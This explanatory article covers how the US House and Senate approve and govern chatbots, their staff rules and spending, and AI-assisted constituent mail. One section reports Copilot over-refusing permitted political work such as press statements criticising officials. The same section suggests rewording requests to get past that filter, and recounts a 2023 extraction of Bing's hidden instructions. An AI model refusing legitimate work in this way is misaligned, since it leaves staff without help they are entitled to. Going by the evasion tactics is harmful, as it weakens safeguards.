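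Other objections would remain even with a perfect score on that test. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who runs the consultancy Good Tech Advisory, told Transformer that the public has no way to question how and why lawmakers used these tools. Representative Norma Torres, a California Democrat, said that members and their staff are responsible for what they introduce and that this "cannot be outsourced to a chatbot". Both objections are about people's conduct, and they would also apply to a member who introduced a lobbyist's bill without reading it, as members did long before chatbots.

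Ballou holds that AI can help lawmakers process information but cannot replace the art of drafting. A staffer could still have a chatbot interview them about a bill using the questions in the office's drafting guide, such as who is covered, who pays, and what happens to DC. Starting from a one-page memo of the answers instead of 12 pages of statutory text would save the attorney time. The office does ask members to send draft language for one part of a bill, the opening findings and statements of purpose, which explain why the bill is needed. A chatbot could write those quite well, although the office considers them generally unnecessary.

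So far, the known problems are in drafts on their way to the lawyers. Politico reported that no bill voted on by either chamber had been found to be wholly AI-written, but a single edit by an attorney would be enough to keep a bill out of that category. The Luna incident in June concerned only the summary of an amendment. The office's confidentiality also keeps the original drafts from the public, and one staffer told Politico that using AI still feels taboo and that those who do it seldom mention it.

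## The House's Copilot licenses and the rules for using them

Some staffers who keep quiet about using a chatbot may not know whether the House allows it. The rules have changed several times since June 2023, when the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation. The House banned Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, and in September 2025 the Speaker announced that 6,000 staffers would get it.

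### From a private meeting to a House policy

The CAO, Catherine Szpindor, imposed the ban because she was worried about Copilot leaking House data, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024). The ban was probably meant to be temporary. The Committee on House Administration published a series of progress reports through 2024, starting with *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023). A later report in the series describes the CAO removing the commercial version from House computers and expecting a government version within months. Offices could keep using ChatGPT Plus. The CAO had stopped paying for it in February, but had also stopped requiring users to report on it, hoping more people would use it.

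On March 19, 2024, the committee held a private meeting on how much authority the House might delegate to AI. About 150 chiefs of staff, the aides who run member offices, attended, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If each came from a different office, they represented about a third of the House. The committee said only that senior staff from "many" offices took part. The House's senior officers and four outside experts also participated. One of the experts was from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose framework for managing AI risks the House was following.

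This meeting helped produce the House's first general principles for AI, which the committee called guardrails. The Post reported that the first AI guidance for Capitol Hill came out of the meeting, but the House had issued rules for ChatGPT nine months earlier. Under the guardrails, people should make the significant decisions, offices should have clear policies and know which AI tools they use, and the House should test tools before staff rely on them and keep checking them afterward. The committee also called for training and for openness about AI use, though for legislation it suggested only "considerations for disclosing" AI's part in the drafting. In a footnote, the committee disclosed that humans wrote the early drafts of the guardrails, used an AI tool midway to make the text clearer and shorter, and then reviewed the result.

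The Committee on House Administration asked the CAO for a formal AI policy in August 2023 and received it in late June 2024. House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8) took effect on August 28, according to ExecutiveGov, and the committee announced it on September 19 in *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024). The policy sets out principles for using AI, permitted and prohibited uses, and duties to protect House data. The committee must review it at least once a year because rules for chatbots go out of date quickly.

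HITPOL 8 also created a process for approving new tools. A staffer suggests a tool or a use, the CAO's office checks its security and recommends a decision, and the committee approves or rejects it. The House can fast-track low-risk uses, such as AI that supplements assistive technology. The process covers more than chatbots because the committee had found that AI was already spreading through the House in software that offices had bought for other purposes. For example, an update might add an AI writing feature to an office's mail program without anyone having decided to adopt AI.

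The policy is not public, so outsiders know it mainly through the committee's summaries and the Post's reporting. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools or the standards for approval. In an interview with Tews, Wilson listed the House's approved chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with Copilot available across the chamber. The Senate has not approved Claude, so aides in the two chambers may be working under different rules.

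### What the House bought

Speaker Mike Johnson announced the Copilot deal on September 17, 2025, at the Congressional Hackathon, an annual event about technology in Congress. FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025) reported that he said Congress would "make history". Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reported that technical staff had been testing Copilot since June and that early adopters and leadership staff would get access next. Other offices could sign up from January 2026.

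The House chose M365 Copilot, a version that can connect to a user's email and files. For example, an aide could ask it what the office told a farmers' group last spring without first finding the letter and pasting it into a chatbot. The House already used Microsoft's email and office software, and officials thought staying with one company would keep congressional work more secure.

By August 2026 roughly half of the licenses were in use, and House officials had extended the original one-year deal. Some licenses may be unused because a member bans AI or an office hasn't met the conditions for getting Copilot.

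How much the House paid is also unclear. In 2025 several AI companies offered their products to the government for $1, and Johnson's office said it was discussing that price with Microsoft. POPVOX searched House spending records from January 2025 through March 2026 and found no entry naming Copilot. The CAO paid Microsoft about $2.18 million in that period, but the records list the payments under descriptions such as "maintenance / repairs" and don't show how much, if any, was for Copilot. At a very low price, the House would waste little money on unused licenses, but it could become dependent on a product that costs far more when the offer ends.

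Many offices kept paying for AI tools other than Copilot, and ChatGPT accounted for 72% of the AI spending that POPVOX could identify. Staff may have kept ChatGPT because Copilot won't do some of the work that congressional offices do most often.

### Where the prohibitions leave doubt

A House office is supposed to have its own written AI policy before it gets Copilot. The Post reported that this is the rule "in theory" and that nobody seems to know how many offices have a policy. An office can start from POPVOX Foundation's template, *Generative AI Use Policy*, which bars staff from entering constituents' data, personnel data or unpublished drafts, and calls for them to report misuse.

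House guidance prohibits staff from giving a chatbot sensitive material, including information about constituents, and from using one to create deepfakes, decide personnel matters or finalize legislation. Each of these four rules is harder to apply to a particular task than it sounds.

Staff may use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent but must not give it information that identifies the constituent. Deleting the name and address is enough for a letter that supports a bill, but not for one from a dairy farmer who names her village and describes waiting for a kidney transplant, because her neighbors would recognize her. The rule is harder to apply when Copilot is connected to email. An aide who asks it to summarize the morning's messages types nothing about constituents, but the inbox may contain their letters. House officials may consider this safe within their own system, which would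 mean the rule depends on which chatbot receives the data.

It is also unclear whether the aide who gave a personal Claude account years of text messages with reporters followed the rules. The reporters may not be constituents, but their private messages could easily count as sensitive material. Claude is an approved tool, but the approval probably doesn't cover an account that the House does not control.

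Whether a deepfake is allowed may depend on the rule's exact wording. The committee's 2024 summary described the prohibited use as generating deepfake images and using them "without the owner's permission", whereas the Post's summary of the current guidance mentions no exception for permission. One Republican member has chatbots draw cartoons of him, his aide told the Post. That should be allowed under either version, since he asked for the cartoons and nobody would mistake them for real images. Representative Jennifer Wexton's cloned voice would be allowed under a rule with an exception for consent but might break a rule without one. "Owner" is also an odd word to use, because the person in a photograph often doesn't own it. An office could have a photographer's permission to alter a picture of a witness and still deceive people about what the witness did.

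An office can't let Copilot choose whom to hire, but it can presumably use Copilot to write a job advertisement. It is harder to tell whether uses between these two count as personnel decisions. If an office gets 200 applications for an internship and asks Copilot for the ten strongest, a person will pick the intern, but Copilot will have eliminated 190 applicants whose applications nobody in the office has read. Asking for a one-paragraph summary of every application would be safer, although an office that had adopted the POPVOX template unchanged could not upload the applications.

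The rule on legislation allows a chatbot to help write a bill as long as a person finishes it. Read literally, this could prohibit a staffer who writes a bill alone from running a grammar check just before filing, yet allow another to have Copilot write the whole bill and then change one comma. The rule presumably means that a person must read the final text and take responsibility for it, and it would be better if it required that. The Republican aide who writes appropriations amendments with Copilot would then be within the rules if he checked them properly.

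Older guidance adds to the confusion. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a guide for congressional offices from the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, reproduces an earlier House instruction not to share drafts of legislation, speeches or press releases with AI tools. A staffer who learned that rule could reasonably think that much of what colleagues now do with Copilot is forbidden.

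### Why Copilot won't criticize politicians

Copilot refuses House staffers' requests to criticize a party, a politician or a political group. One refusal that a staffer shared with the Post's reporters included "writing tweets that attack Democrats, Republicans" among the things it wouldn't do. The refusals may not always be consistent. The POPVOX Foundation wrote in a comment under Decker's article that it had heard from Hill staff that the filters sometimes block political output.

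Microsoft's published rules do not fully explain this. A Microsoft guide to blocked prompts covers impersonation, copyright, illegal and unsafe content, and manipulation, but does not mention criticism of politicians. Microsoft says its code of conduct bans deceptive AI election content, such as faked audio of a candidate, but an accurate tweet about a senator's voting record is not deceptive.

Microsoft has been cautious about politics since at least 2023. That year Kevin Liu, a user, got its Bing chatbot, the forerunner of Copilot, to reveal its instructions, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison quoted. The instructions barred it from writing jokes, poems, tweets and similar content "for influential politicians, activists or state heads". In early 2025 the consumer version of Copilot would not say when France's next elections were, though ChatGPT answered the same question in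 detail, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft says ChatGPT is not better than Copilot*.

Microsoft probably has a commercial reason for these refusals. It sells to governments run by both parties, and a single screenshot of Copilot writing a nastier attack on one party than on the other could cause it a good deal of trouble. The Missouri Attorney General (2025) had already accused Microsoft's chatbot of open bias and asked whether the company designed its algorithms to disfavor people for their political affiliation. Microsoft would have to decide what is fair in order to write criticism of both parties fairly, while refusing everyone takes less work and is much easier to defend.

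A filter on criticism might also appeal to House officials because staff may not use official resources for campaigning, but it would enforce that rule poorly. The rule depends on a text's purpose, not on whether it criticizes anyone. The filter could block a press release attacking the president's budget, which can be official business, and miss an entirely positive message asking people to vote for the member, which is campaigning.

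The refusals affect some staff much more than others. A caseworker helping someone with a late pension payment may never see one, while a press secretary may see them every day, especially in the party that doesn't hold the White House, since much of its work is criticizing the administration. Writing speeches for someone else is a large part of a congressional aide's job, and it could run into a different block. Microsoft's guide lists "Write a motivational speech by Satya Nadella", the company's chief executive, as an example of a prompt that Copilot rejects as impersonation, and suggests asking for a speech inspired by Nadella's leadership style instead.

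Rewording a request will often help. Staffers can ask for a bill's weaknesses without naming its sponsor, then add the political points themselves. The House might also be able to relax the filter. Microsoft lets administrators allow chosen employees to turn off protection against harmful content for work such as criminal investigations, but its instructions don't mention political requests. For most aides, the simplest solution is to use ChatGPT or Claude instead. If they use a personal account because the filter blocked a request, House data loses the security that the House bought Copilot to provide.

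### Penalties and training

An aide who breaks the rules could in theory lose access to AI tools, be fired, or even face fines and prison. The most severe penalties presumably apply only if the misuse also breaks a criminal law. Nobody the Post's reporters asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone. People familiar with House operations said they knew of no enforcement by the CAO, whose spokesperson declined to comment.

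Rule breakers may still face consequences, since members hire and fire their own staff and an office can deal with a mistake without telling anyone. The Republican press secretary who caught her assistant using AI in the boss's voice responded with what she called "a very robust conversation". But the House mostly relies on staffers to report their colleagues or themselves. Most of the staffers the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules, so they might not recognize a violation.

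In spring 2024 the committee urged the CAO to start training staff immediately rather than wait for the formal policy, but the CAO waited. It had set up an AI Center of Excellence that April without its own staff or budget. In March 2026 Wilson told House appropriators, in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, that the center still had neither. Microsoft began delivering training hosted by the House in February 2026, a month after offices could start signing up for Copilot.

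Microsoft is an awkward choice to teach staff when to use another company's chatbot or none at all, though it knows Copilot best. Wilson trains one office at a time, because staff often won't admit in a large briefing that they have never written a prompt. The sessions begin with what the House and the member allow, and if the office has no AI policy, they give the chief of staff a chance to start one. Wilson told Tews that the House's technology staff have avoided detailed advice on uses because they want members to set the limits. That respects members' authority over their offices, but it doesn't help aides whose boss has never raised the subject.

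### Keeping up with the executive branch

People familiar with House operations told the Post that the House also adopted AI quickly because the Trump administration has pushed it throughout the government. One of them said that if Congress doesn't keep pace, "then we're not performing effective oversight." The Committee on House Administration made a similar argument in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. It warned that Congress had long lagged behind the executive branch in technology, and that the gap would increasingly limit what House staff could oversee.

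One argument for letting congressional aides use chatbots is that a chatbot could help them find the pages that matter when an agency with thousands of employees and good AI tools produces far more documents than a few committee aides can read. Another is that aides who have seen a chatbot cite a bill that doesn't exist are likely to ask better questions about an agency that uses one to review benefit claims.

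Both points are sound, but a chatbot can't make an agency hand over its records or make a committee's majority investigate its own president. If the agency and the committee use the same model, they may also share its mistakes. Copilot in particular may refuse to help an aide write a statement criticizing a cabinet secretary. A better argument for AI in oversight would be evidence that committees using it find things they would otherwise have missed. The House could look for this by giving two teams the same agency documents and letting only one use Copilot.

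Wilson put a price on catching up. In March 2026 she asked appropriators for three sums, which come to $2.15 million:

| Request | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Capacity and Technology Office | $1,000,000 | An independent, nonpartisan House office, starting with six staff, to train members and aides and answer their questions |
| Technology experimentation fund | $650,000 | One year of AI trials in eight support offices, including $250,000 for the Congressional Budget Office and $100,000 for the Congressional Research Service |
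| The CAO's technology staff | $500,000 | More people to review new tools, and faster reviews for low-risk ones |

The request for faster reviews responds to delays that better training can't fix. Wilson testified that approval often takes more than a year, by which time an AI company may have replaced the product several times, and that some submissions never get a formal answer. A small update to an approved tool goes through the same process as software that would read constituents' files. Wilson would reserve the full review for software with that kind of access. The proposed training office would do much the same work as POPVOX Foundation, so the foundation knows the need unusually well but is also obviously attached to its own approach.

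Wilson also argued against expecting AI to be perfect. The acting Librarian of Congress had asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform for the Congressional Research Service while saying that the service could not tolerate a single hallucination. Wilson said no AI system can meet that standard and warned that the platform would go unused. The service has been testing AI on bill summaries for years and still has thousands of bills without one. To clear that backlog, an occasional error seems acceptable in a summary that an analyst will check. It would be much less acceptable in a confidential memo that a member relies on in a vote.

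The three requests were for the 2027 legislative branch funding bill, which the full House had not yet voted on as of July 30. The spending cut that House appropriators approved makes a new office harder to fund, but it doesn't rule out items this small. One of Wilson's proposals, which would cost almost nothing, was for appropriators to direct the CAO to publish its technology requirements and explain how to submit a tool for approval.

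## The Senate's approved chatbots and one senator's office policy

The Senate doesn't publish its requirements for AI tools either, but reporters obtained the one-page memo approving three. On March 9, 2026, the Senate's chief information officer, who works under the Sergeant at Arms, cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official use. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* prints the full text.

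### What the memo gives staff

The main change is that the approval covers use "with Senate data". In December 2023, the same office had rated ChatGPT and the predecessors of Gemini and Copilot a "moderate" risk if staff followed certain controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023). Staff could use them only for research and evaluation, or with data that wasn't sensitive.

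FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that in October 2025 the Senate created two tiers of approval, one for non-sensitive data and a stricter one for official Senate data. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were the first chatbots to pass the stricter tier. An aide who could already ask ChatGPT to explain a published bill can now presumably also give it the office's unpublished notes on the bill.

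Every Senate employee got Copilot Chat immediately and could also have one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise. Jennifer Hemingway, the Sergeant at Arms, asked for $2.8 million for the Senate to keep paying for AI licenses after the 2026 fiscal year, which would be $400 per person if 7,000 people used them. She made the request in her testimony for *A Review of the Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Requests* (2026), an April 22 hearing of the Senate Appropriations Committee, which published the testimony.

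The memo recommends Copilot for "routine Senate work", such as drafting and editing documents, summarizing information, preparing talking points and briefings, and doing research and analysis. These tasks cover most of what a legislative assistant writes. The House's written rules are stricter. Its 2024 policy requires a manager's approval before staff use AI to draft a member's talking points, according to *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, a New York Times story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

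The Senate's version of Copilot can read only what a user puts into a prompt. It doesn't search email, shared folders, internal drives or Teams chats on its own, whereas the version the House bought can connect to a user's email and files. A Senate aide who wants a summary of five briefing papers has to find them and add them to the prompt. This is less convenient, but the aide always knows what Copilot has received.

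According to the memo, anything an aide shares with Copilot stays inside the government version of Microsoft's software. The memo gives no such details about Gemini or ChatGPT. The Senate also advises staff not to enter certain Senate data, namely personally identifiable information and details of physical security, according to the Spokesman-Review, which cites the POPVOX Foundation's review of the internal rules.

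For everything else, the memo refers staff to the Senate's AI policy, which is not public, and to their own offices' policies. It doesn't mention classified work, for which committee aides with security clearances follow strict protocols. The Times could not find out whether those aides had received specific advice on chatbots. A spokesperson for Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee declined to comment, citing security, and the committee's Republicans did not immediately respond.

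### Claude is not on the list

Six weeks after the memo, over a dozen Democratic senators described their use of chatbots in NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*. They most often mentioned Claude, which the Senate had not approved. Angus King had consulted it during a hearing that week, and Mark Kelly of Arizona had tried to build his own applications with it.

This doesn't necessarily mean that they broke a rule. The memo concerns Senate data, and a question about wind power contains none. The Senate also doesn't publish its list of tools approved for non-sensitive work, so Claude may be on it. The Next Web's *Congress hasn't written AI's rules yet* says that the Senate bars Claude "for official use outright", which goes further than this evidence. But a senator who gave Claude a confidential draft would be putting Senate data into a tool the chamber had not cleared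 for it.

Wilson told Tews in June that the Senate had still not approved Claude, and on August 13 the Post listed it as cleared only in the House, with more tools under review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

The memo came out during a dispute between Claude's maker, Anthropic, and the Trump administration. Anthropic had said that AI models were not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. By March 3 President Trump had barred the company from all government business, and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had promised to "pull out all the stops" against the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate's Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) calls unprecedented. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*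 reported that the State Department, the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using Claude.

The Senate has given no public reason for leaving Claude out, and the Sergeant at Arms did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it approves tools. The timing has led people to connect the omission with Trump's order, but that order applied to executive agencies, not to Congress, and the House kept Claude on its own list. Anthropic had also offered Claude to all three branches of government. Its *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government* cites the company's certification under FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for sensitive but unclassified data. The Senate makes its own assessments, however, and no record of one for Claude is public.

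### Elissa Slotkin's rules for her staff

The memo leaves each senator to decide how much of the office's work a chatbot should do. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has described her approach in more detail than most. In April 2026 she told NOTUS that her staff should use their best discretion but were "personally responsible" for any information they gave her. By August she and her staff had worked out a fuller policy, which the Post described.

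Slotkin's staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate "final products" such as floor speeches or public remarks. They must take AI training, and they may not upload anything containing personal information about constituents or the senator. The office holds unannounced spot checks. Slotkin told the Post that she didn't want to ban the newest tools but "didn't want absolute schlock showing up in my memos".

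Much of Slotkin's policy resembles the POPVOX Foundation's template for congressional offices, *Generative AI Use Policy*, which also protects personal data and makes staff responsible for what they produce. But Slotkin requires training, which the template only encourages, and has someone check for misuse, while the template relies on staff to report it.

The policy is easiest to apply to a briefing memo. Suppose an aide has to brief Slotkin on a 200-page public report about shipbuilding. The aide can have ChatGPT summarize each chapter and find the passages on costs, then read those passages and write the memo. The policy is less clear on whether ChatGPT may write the memo. Its two examples of final products are both public, and a memo is internal, but Slotkin's remark about schlock suggests that she wouldn't want a memo that nobody had rewritten. Either way, the policy addresses the worst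 risk, a factual error such as a wrong price for a submarine, by holding the aide responsible even if ChatGPT made the mistake.

A floor speech is a stricter case because the policy specifically mentions it. The aide could still ask ChatGPT for the number of Michigan jobs that depend on a program, objections the other side might raise, or a shorter version of a clumsy sentence. The policy as the Post described it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT may write a first draft that the aide then reworks. An aide who changes every sentence has probably written a new speech, but changing only the opening and the name of the town isn't enough. The office could avoid the problem by requiring staff to write the first draft themselves and letting AI comment on it. Staff would then also have to decide what the senator wants to argue before a chatbot suggests something.

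The ban on personal data affects speeches too. If a speech tells the story of a veteran in Flint who waited months for surgery, the aide has to leave the story out of the prompt and add it by hand. The ban also covers Slotkin's own information, so staff probably can't give a chatbot her private calendar, although other senators told NOTUS they use AI to organize their schedules.

A hearing question starts as an internal note and becomes public when the senator asks it. Senator Elissa Slotkin pressed Trump administration nominees on the military's use of AI in a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in early 2026, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). For a hearing like that, an aide could ask a chatbot to search a nominee's published speeches for comments on autonomous weapons and suggest ten questions. Under the policy, a person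 should then choose one, check the quotation it relies on and put it in the senator's words. The check is essential because a misquoted nominee could truthfully deny the remark and avoid the question, using up some of Slotkin's time. The aide would have to keep anything learned in a classified briefing out of the prompt.

Spot checks are the most unusual part of the policy, since neither chamber seems to enforce its own AI rules. They don't need to be extensive. If one in ten documents broke the rules, a random check of ten would include at least one violation about 65% of the time. But the checker would have to recognize it, and a polished AI draft from an aide's personal account may look like the aide's own work. The Post didn't report what the inspections examine. A sensible inspection would pick a few claims in a memo and ask the aide where each came from, which would also catch careless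 mistakes made without AI.

No results yet show whether the policy improves the office's work. It is a good model mainly because it is specific enough for a new aide to follow, though it is unclear about first drafts. Offices where the chief of staff has no time for inspections may find it harder to copy.

### Where "nine of ten AI dollars" comes from

In 2026 The Next Web reported that Congress "already spends nine of every ten AI dollars with OpenAI", ChatGPT's maker. The figure comes from CNBC, which searched the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statement of Disbursements*, a quarterly public spending report, for payments to named AI vendors in the year to March 2026.

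CNBC found $100,580 in spending on ChatGPT across 798 transactions and $13,160 on Claude across 37, according to Quartz. ChatGPT accounted for 88% of the money. The two amounts add up to CNBC's reported total of $113,740, so the comparison in effect covered only ChatGPT and Claude.

POPVOX's figure of 72% comes from the same kind of records but is lower because it also counts other AI products, including the transcription service Otter.ai and the audio and video editor Descript. Counting only ChatGPT and Claude, ChatGPT's share of the spending in POPVOX's data is 89%, almost the same as CNBC's figure.

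Neither can count Copilot, because the spending records don't name it. The House's administrators paid Microsoft $2.18 million in the 15 months POPVOX studied. If 5% of that was for Copilot, OpenAI's share of POPVOX's total would fall to about 42%, though the House may have paid much less than that for Copilot.

"Congress" is also inaccurate, because CNBC's figures leave out almost all of the Senate. POPVOX found no payments to named AI companies in Senate records, but it warned that this doesn't mean the Senate isn't using AI, and Senate records are harder to search. Hemingway's request for $2.8 million is about 25 times CNBC's total for the House. The division of that money could depend largely on how many Senate staff choose Gemini over ChatGPT, so a share calculated from House subscriptions may soon be of little use.

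Claude's small share is more likely due to OpenAI's head start, since the House gave out its first ChatGPT licenses in 2023. Marci Harris of the POPVOX Foundation said that ChatGPT was "almost synonymous with AI" and compared the name to Kleenex. The Next Web links Claude's share to the Senate's rules and to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but the records come from the House, where staff may use Claude, and about eleven of the twelve months had passed before the administration banned Anthropic.

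### Buying from companies that Congress regulates

Congress is deciding how to regulate the companies that make these chatbots, so the purchases raise a concern about conflicts of interest. Eric Petry of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, worries that offices are settling on one model before lawmakers understand how any of the models behave.

The subscriptions are too small to matter much to the companies. OpenAI spent $1 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, about ten times what CNBC found House offices paying for ChatGPT in a year. Anthropic spent $1.6 million, and both spent far less than the largest technology companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

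Campaign spending is larger still. By the end of June, the two biggest AI political action committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, an average of $1.1 million per candidate. These figures come from another CNBC analysis, *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), which Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. For anyone worried about money influencing AI laws, this spending is a bigger concern than a $20 monthly subscription.

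Dependence on one product is a more serious worry. Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, said a database of her legislative work built with ChatGPT was "saving dozens and dozens of hours every week" of staff time. An office that relies so heavily on one product would be harmed by a law that made the product worse or more expensive. OpenAI has also helped lead training sessions for senior congressional staff, who may come to assume that AI in general works like ChatGPT.

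The usual reply is that Congress buys from regulated companies in every field. Members use airlines, banks and phone networks, and nobody expects them to stop before voting on transport, finance or telecommunications. The House already spends far more on other technology. In POPVOX's data, its payments to Google, including for advertising and YouTube, came to $436,964, nearly four times the amount for ChatGPT.

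This answers the objection about money well but the one about dependence only partly, because an airline doesn't help write the questions for its own chief executive. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified at a Senate committee hearing. An aide preparing for a similar hearing now would have Copilot and either ChatGPT or Gemini, so at least one of the approved tools would come from a company whose executive was testifying.

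There is no evidence that ChatGPT suggests gentler questions for Altman than for other executives, but the possibility would be easy to test. Researchers could ask each chatbot for ten tough questions for the head of each AI company, then have experienced committee staff rate the questions without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Until then, an aide can get questions from a competitor's chatbot or, better, from a person who knows the company's record.

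Using chatbots has not stopped members from proposing limits on AI. Eight days after the Senate's memo, Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the Pentagon from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, and from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization. The bill is weak evidence of independence from the industry because it restricts the Pentagon rather than AI companies, and its rule on autonomous weapons is close to Anthropic's position. Elizabeth Warren, who also uses ChatGPT, is a better example of independence because she has proposed stricter laws for technology companies.

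A low price could be more awkward than a high one, because a company that gives lawmakers a $1 subscription while they consider how to regulate it is doing them a favor. FedScoop could not establish whether the Senate had received such a deal. OpenAI and Google did not respond to its questions about the agreements, and Microsoft declined to comment. The Senate could show whether it did by publishing what it pays for each license.

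## Constituent mail written and answered with AI

The ban on giving chatbots constituents' data matters most for the mail. Americans send Congress more than 81 million emails, calls and requests for tours or help a year, according to Noveck's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*. That averages about 150,000 per member, or 600 every working day. Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress, estimates that handling them takes roughly a third of House staff resources.

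### From the inbox to the reply

Suppose 400 people write to a representative in one week about a bill to make daylight saving time permanent. Many use a form on the member's website, which asks for an address so the office can tell whether they live in the district. The messages go into a correspondence management system, a database run by one of a few approved companies. An intern or legislative correspondent tags each message with the issue and the writer's position, and the office counts the tags to brief the member. If the office has an approved letter on the subject, staff use it. Otherwise the legislative correspondent drafts one, and a senior aide or the member approves it. The system then adds each person's name and address and sends the letters.

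Chatbots are best suited to the drafting step. Because a form letter addresses an issue rather than a particular person, the prompt can consist of the bill, the member's position and the main points people raised, with no names. Ken Ward, who runs the House Digital Service in the CAO's office, writes in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025) that offices were already using AI to help draft form letters by December 2025. Someone who knows the member's views still has to check the draft, because one false sentence would go to all 400 people.

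Sorting is harder to reconcile with the rule, because a chatbot has to read the messages to tag them. Ward listed sorting as a future use and said the obstacle was secure access to the data. Eight months later, the Post's reporters listed sorting among the things staff already do with AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but did not describe how staff do it. Staff may be deleting the names first, though doing that by hand for 400 messages would take about as long as tagging them. They may also be using features of an approved system, or breaking the rule. Matching a message to one of the office's approved letters raises the same problem, but sending the letter does not, because ordinary software can add the names at the end.

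The rule therefore hinders an office little in answering letters about daylight saving time, but much more in answering personal letters, where a useful reply often depends on details that identify the writer.

The House Digital Service is testing a partial solution called CaseCompass for casework, the help offices give people dealing with federal agencies. It uses AI to anonymize cases from 14 member offices and group them by agency and type of problem. The groups could reveal that many people in several districts have had the same trouble with the same agency, which a committee could then investigate, but CaseCompass can't answer constituents' letters.

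Ward also wants the House to store constituent data itself, in what is called a data lake, and let each member decide which tools may use it. A company with a better sorting tool can't get to the data unless the vendor that holds it cooperates. The House has good reason to move carefully, since a member once lost all of the office's constituent records because of a vendor's technical limitations. Ward assured Representative Norma Torres that the plan did not involve putting all the data into a language model, according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), the transcript of a December 17, 2025, hearing.

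Ward said that an aide who gets a request to cosponsor a bill could benefit from seeing at once that 500 constituents had written about the topic, and how they felt. This would be convenient, but it would also give the number of letters more influence just as letters become easier to fake.

### What Noveck and Wilson told the House

Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told the same hearing that the web had made it easier for everyone to talk but not for institutions to listen. She cited a UK government estimate that a public consultation with 30,000 responses needed 25 analysts for three months. That works out to about 24 minutes per response. At that pace, Congress would need about 17,000 full-time readers for its 81 million messages, nearly twice the number of House staff. Many of those messages are simple requests, but offices can't give every message that much attention.

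Her best example was Brazil's Senate, which lets citizens submit questions for committee hearings through a website called e-Cidadania. The site received 46,000 questions for 546 hearings in 2023 and 69,000 for 440 hearings in 2024, so the average per hearing rose from 84 to 157. Senators responded to about 90% of the questions. AI tools now help staff group similar questions and find unusual ones, while the committee chair decides which to ask. But the system dates from 2015 and the Senate has only begun to add AI, so AI can't explain most of the system's success.

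Noveck suggested that a House subcommittee try something similar at a few hearings and offered to adapt Open Feedback, a free tool that students in a program she teaches had built for Boston. It uses questions to help residents clarify their comments, then sorts the comments for city staff. She gave no results for the tool, which the students had built only that fall. In St. Louis, where more than 16,000 residents helped decide how to spend a $250 million legal settlement, the software linked each AI-generated finding to the comments behind it. Congressional offices would need this feature too, so that aides could check whether a summary of 400 letters was fair.

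New Jersey's call centers offer a more direct comparison with congressional offices. Staff answer the calls themselves and use an AI tool to look up information. In several agencies, average waits fell from over 40 minutes to under two, according to Noveck's written testimony (she said three at the hearing). The state also redesigned its phone menus and began calling people back, so the drop wasn't due to AI alone.

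Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation gives examples from other countries in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (2025). Estonia's Bürokratt chatbot lets people use services from 18 agencies, such as renewing an identity card or reporting a car accident. Brazil's lower house uses a tool called Ulysses 6 to group citizens' comments on bills, which can number in the tens of thousands for a single bill. Wilson also imagined a chatbot on a member's website that would tell someone with a lost passport which forms to fill in and connect them with a caseworker.

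The House would first have to approve such a chatbot, and its approval process is slow. POPVOX Foundation submitted one for new staff and interns in February 2025 and was still waiting for a decision ten months later.

### The 2020 experiment with GPT-3

Researchers have worried about mail written by AI since before ChatGPT. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators would answer it, and they describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators and compared the response rates.

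Legislators answered GPT-3's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. On gun control and health care, the response rates were almost identical. On education, GPT-3's letters did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, legislators answered its letters about 4 points less often.

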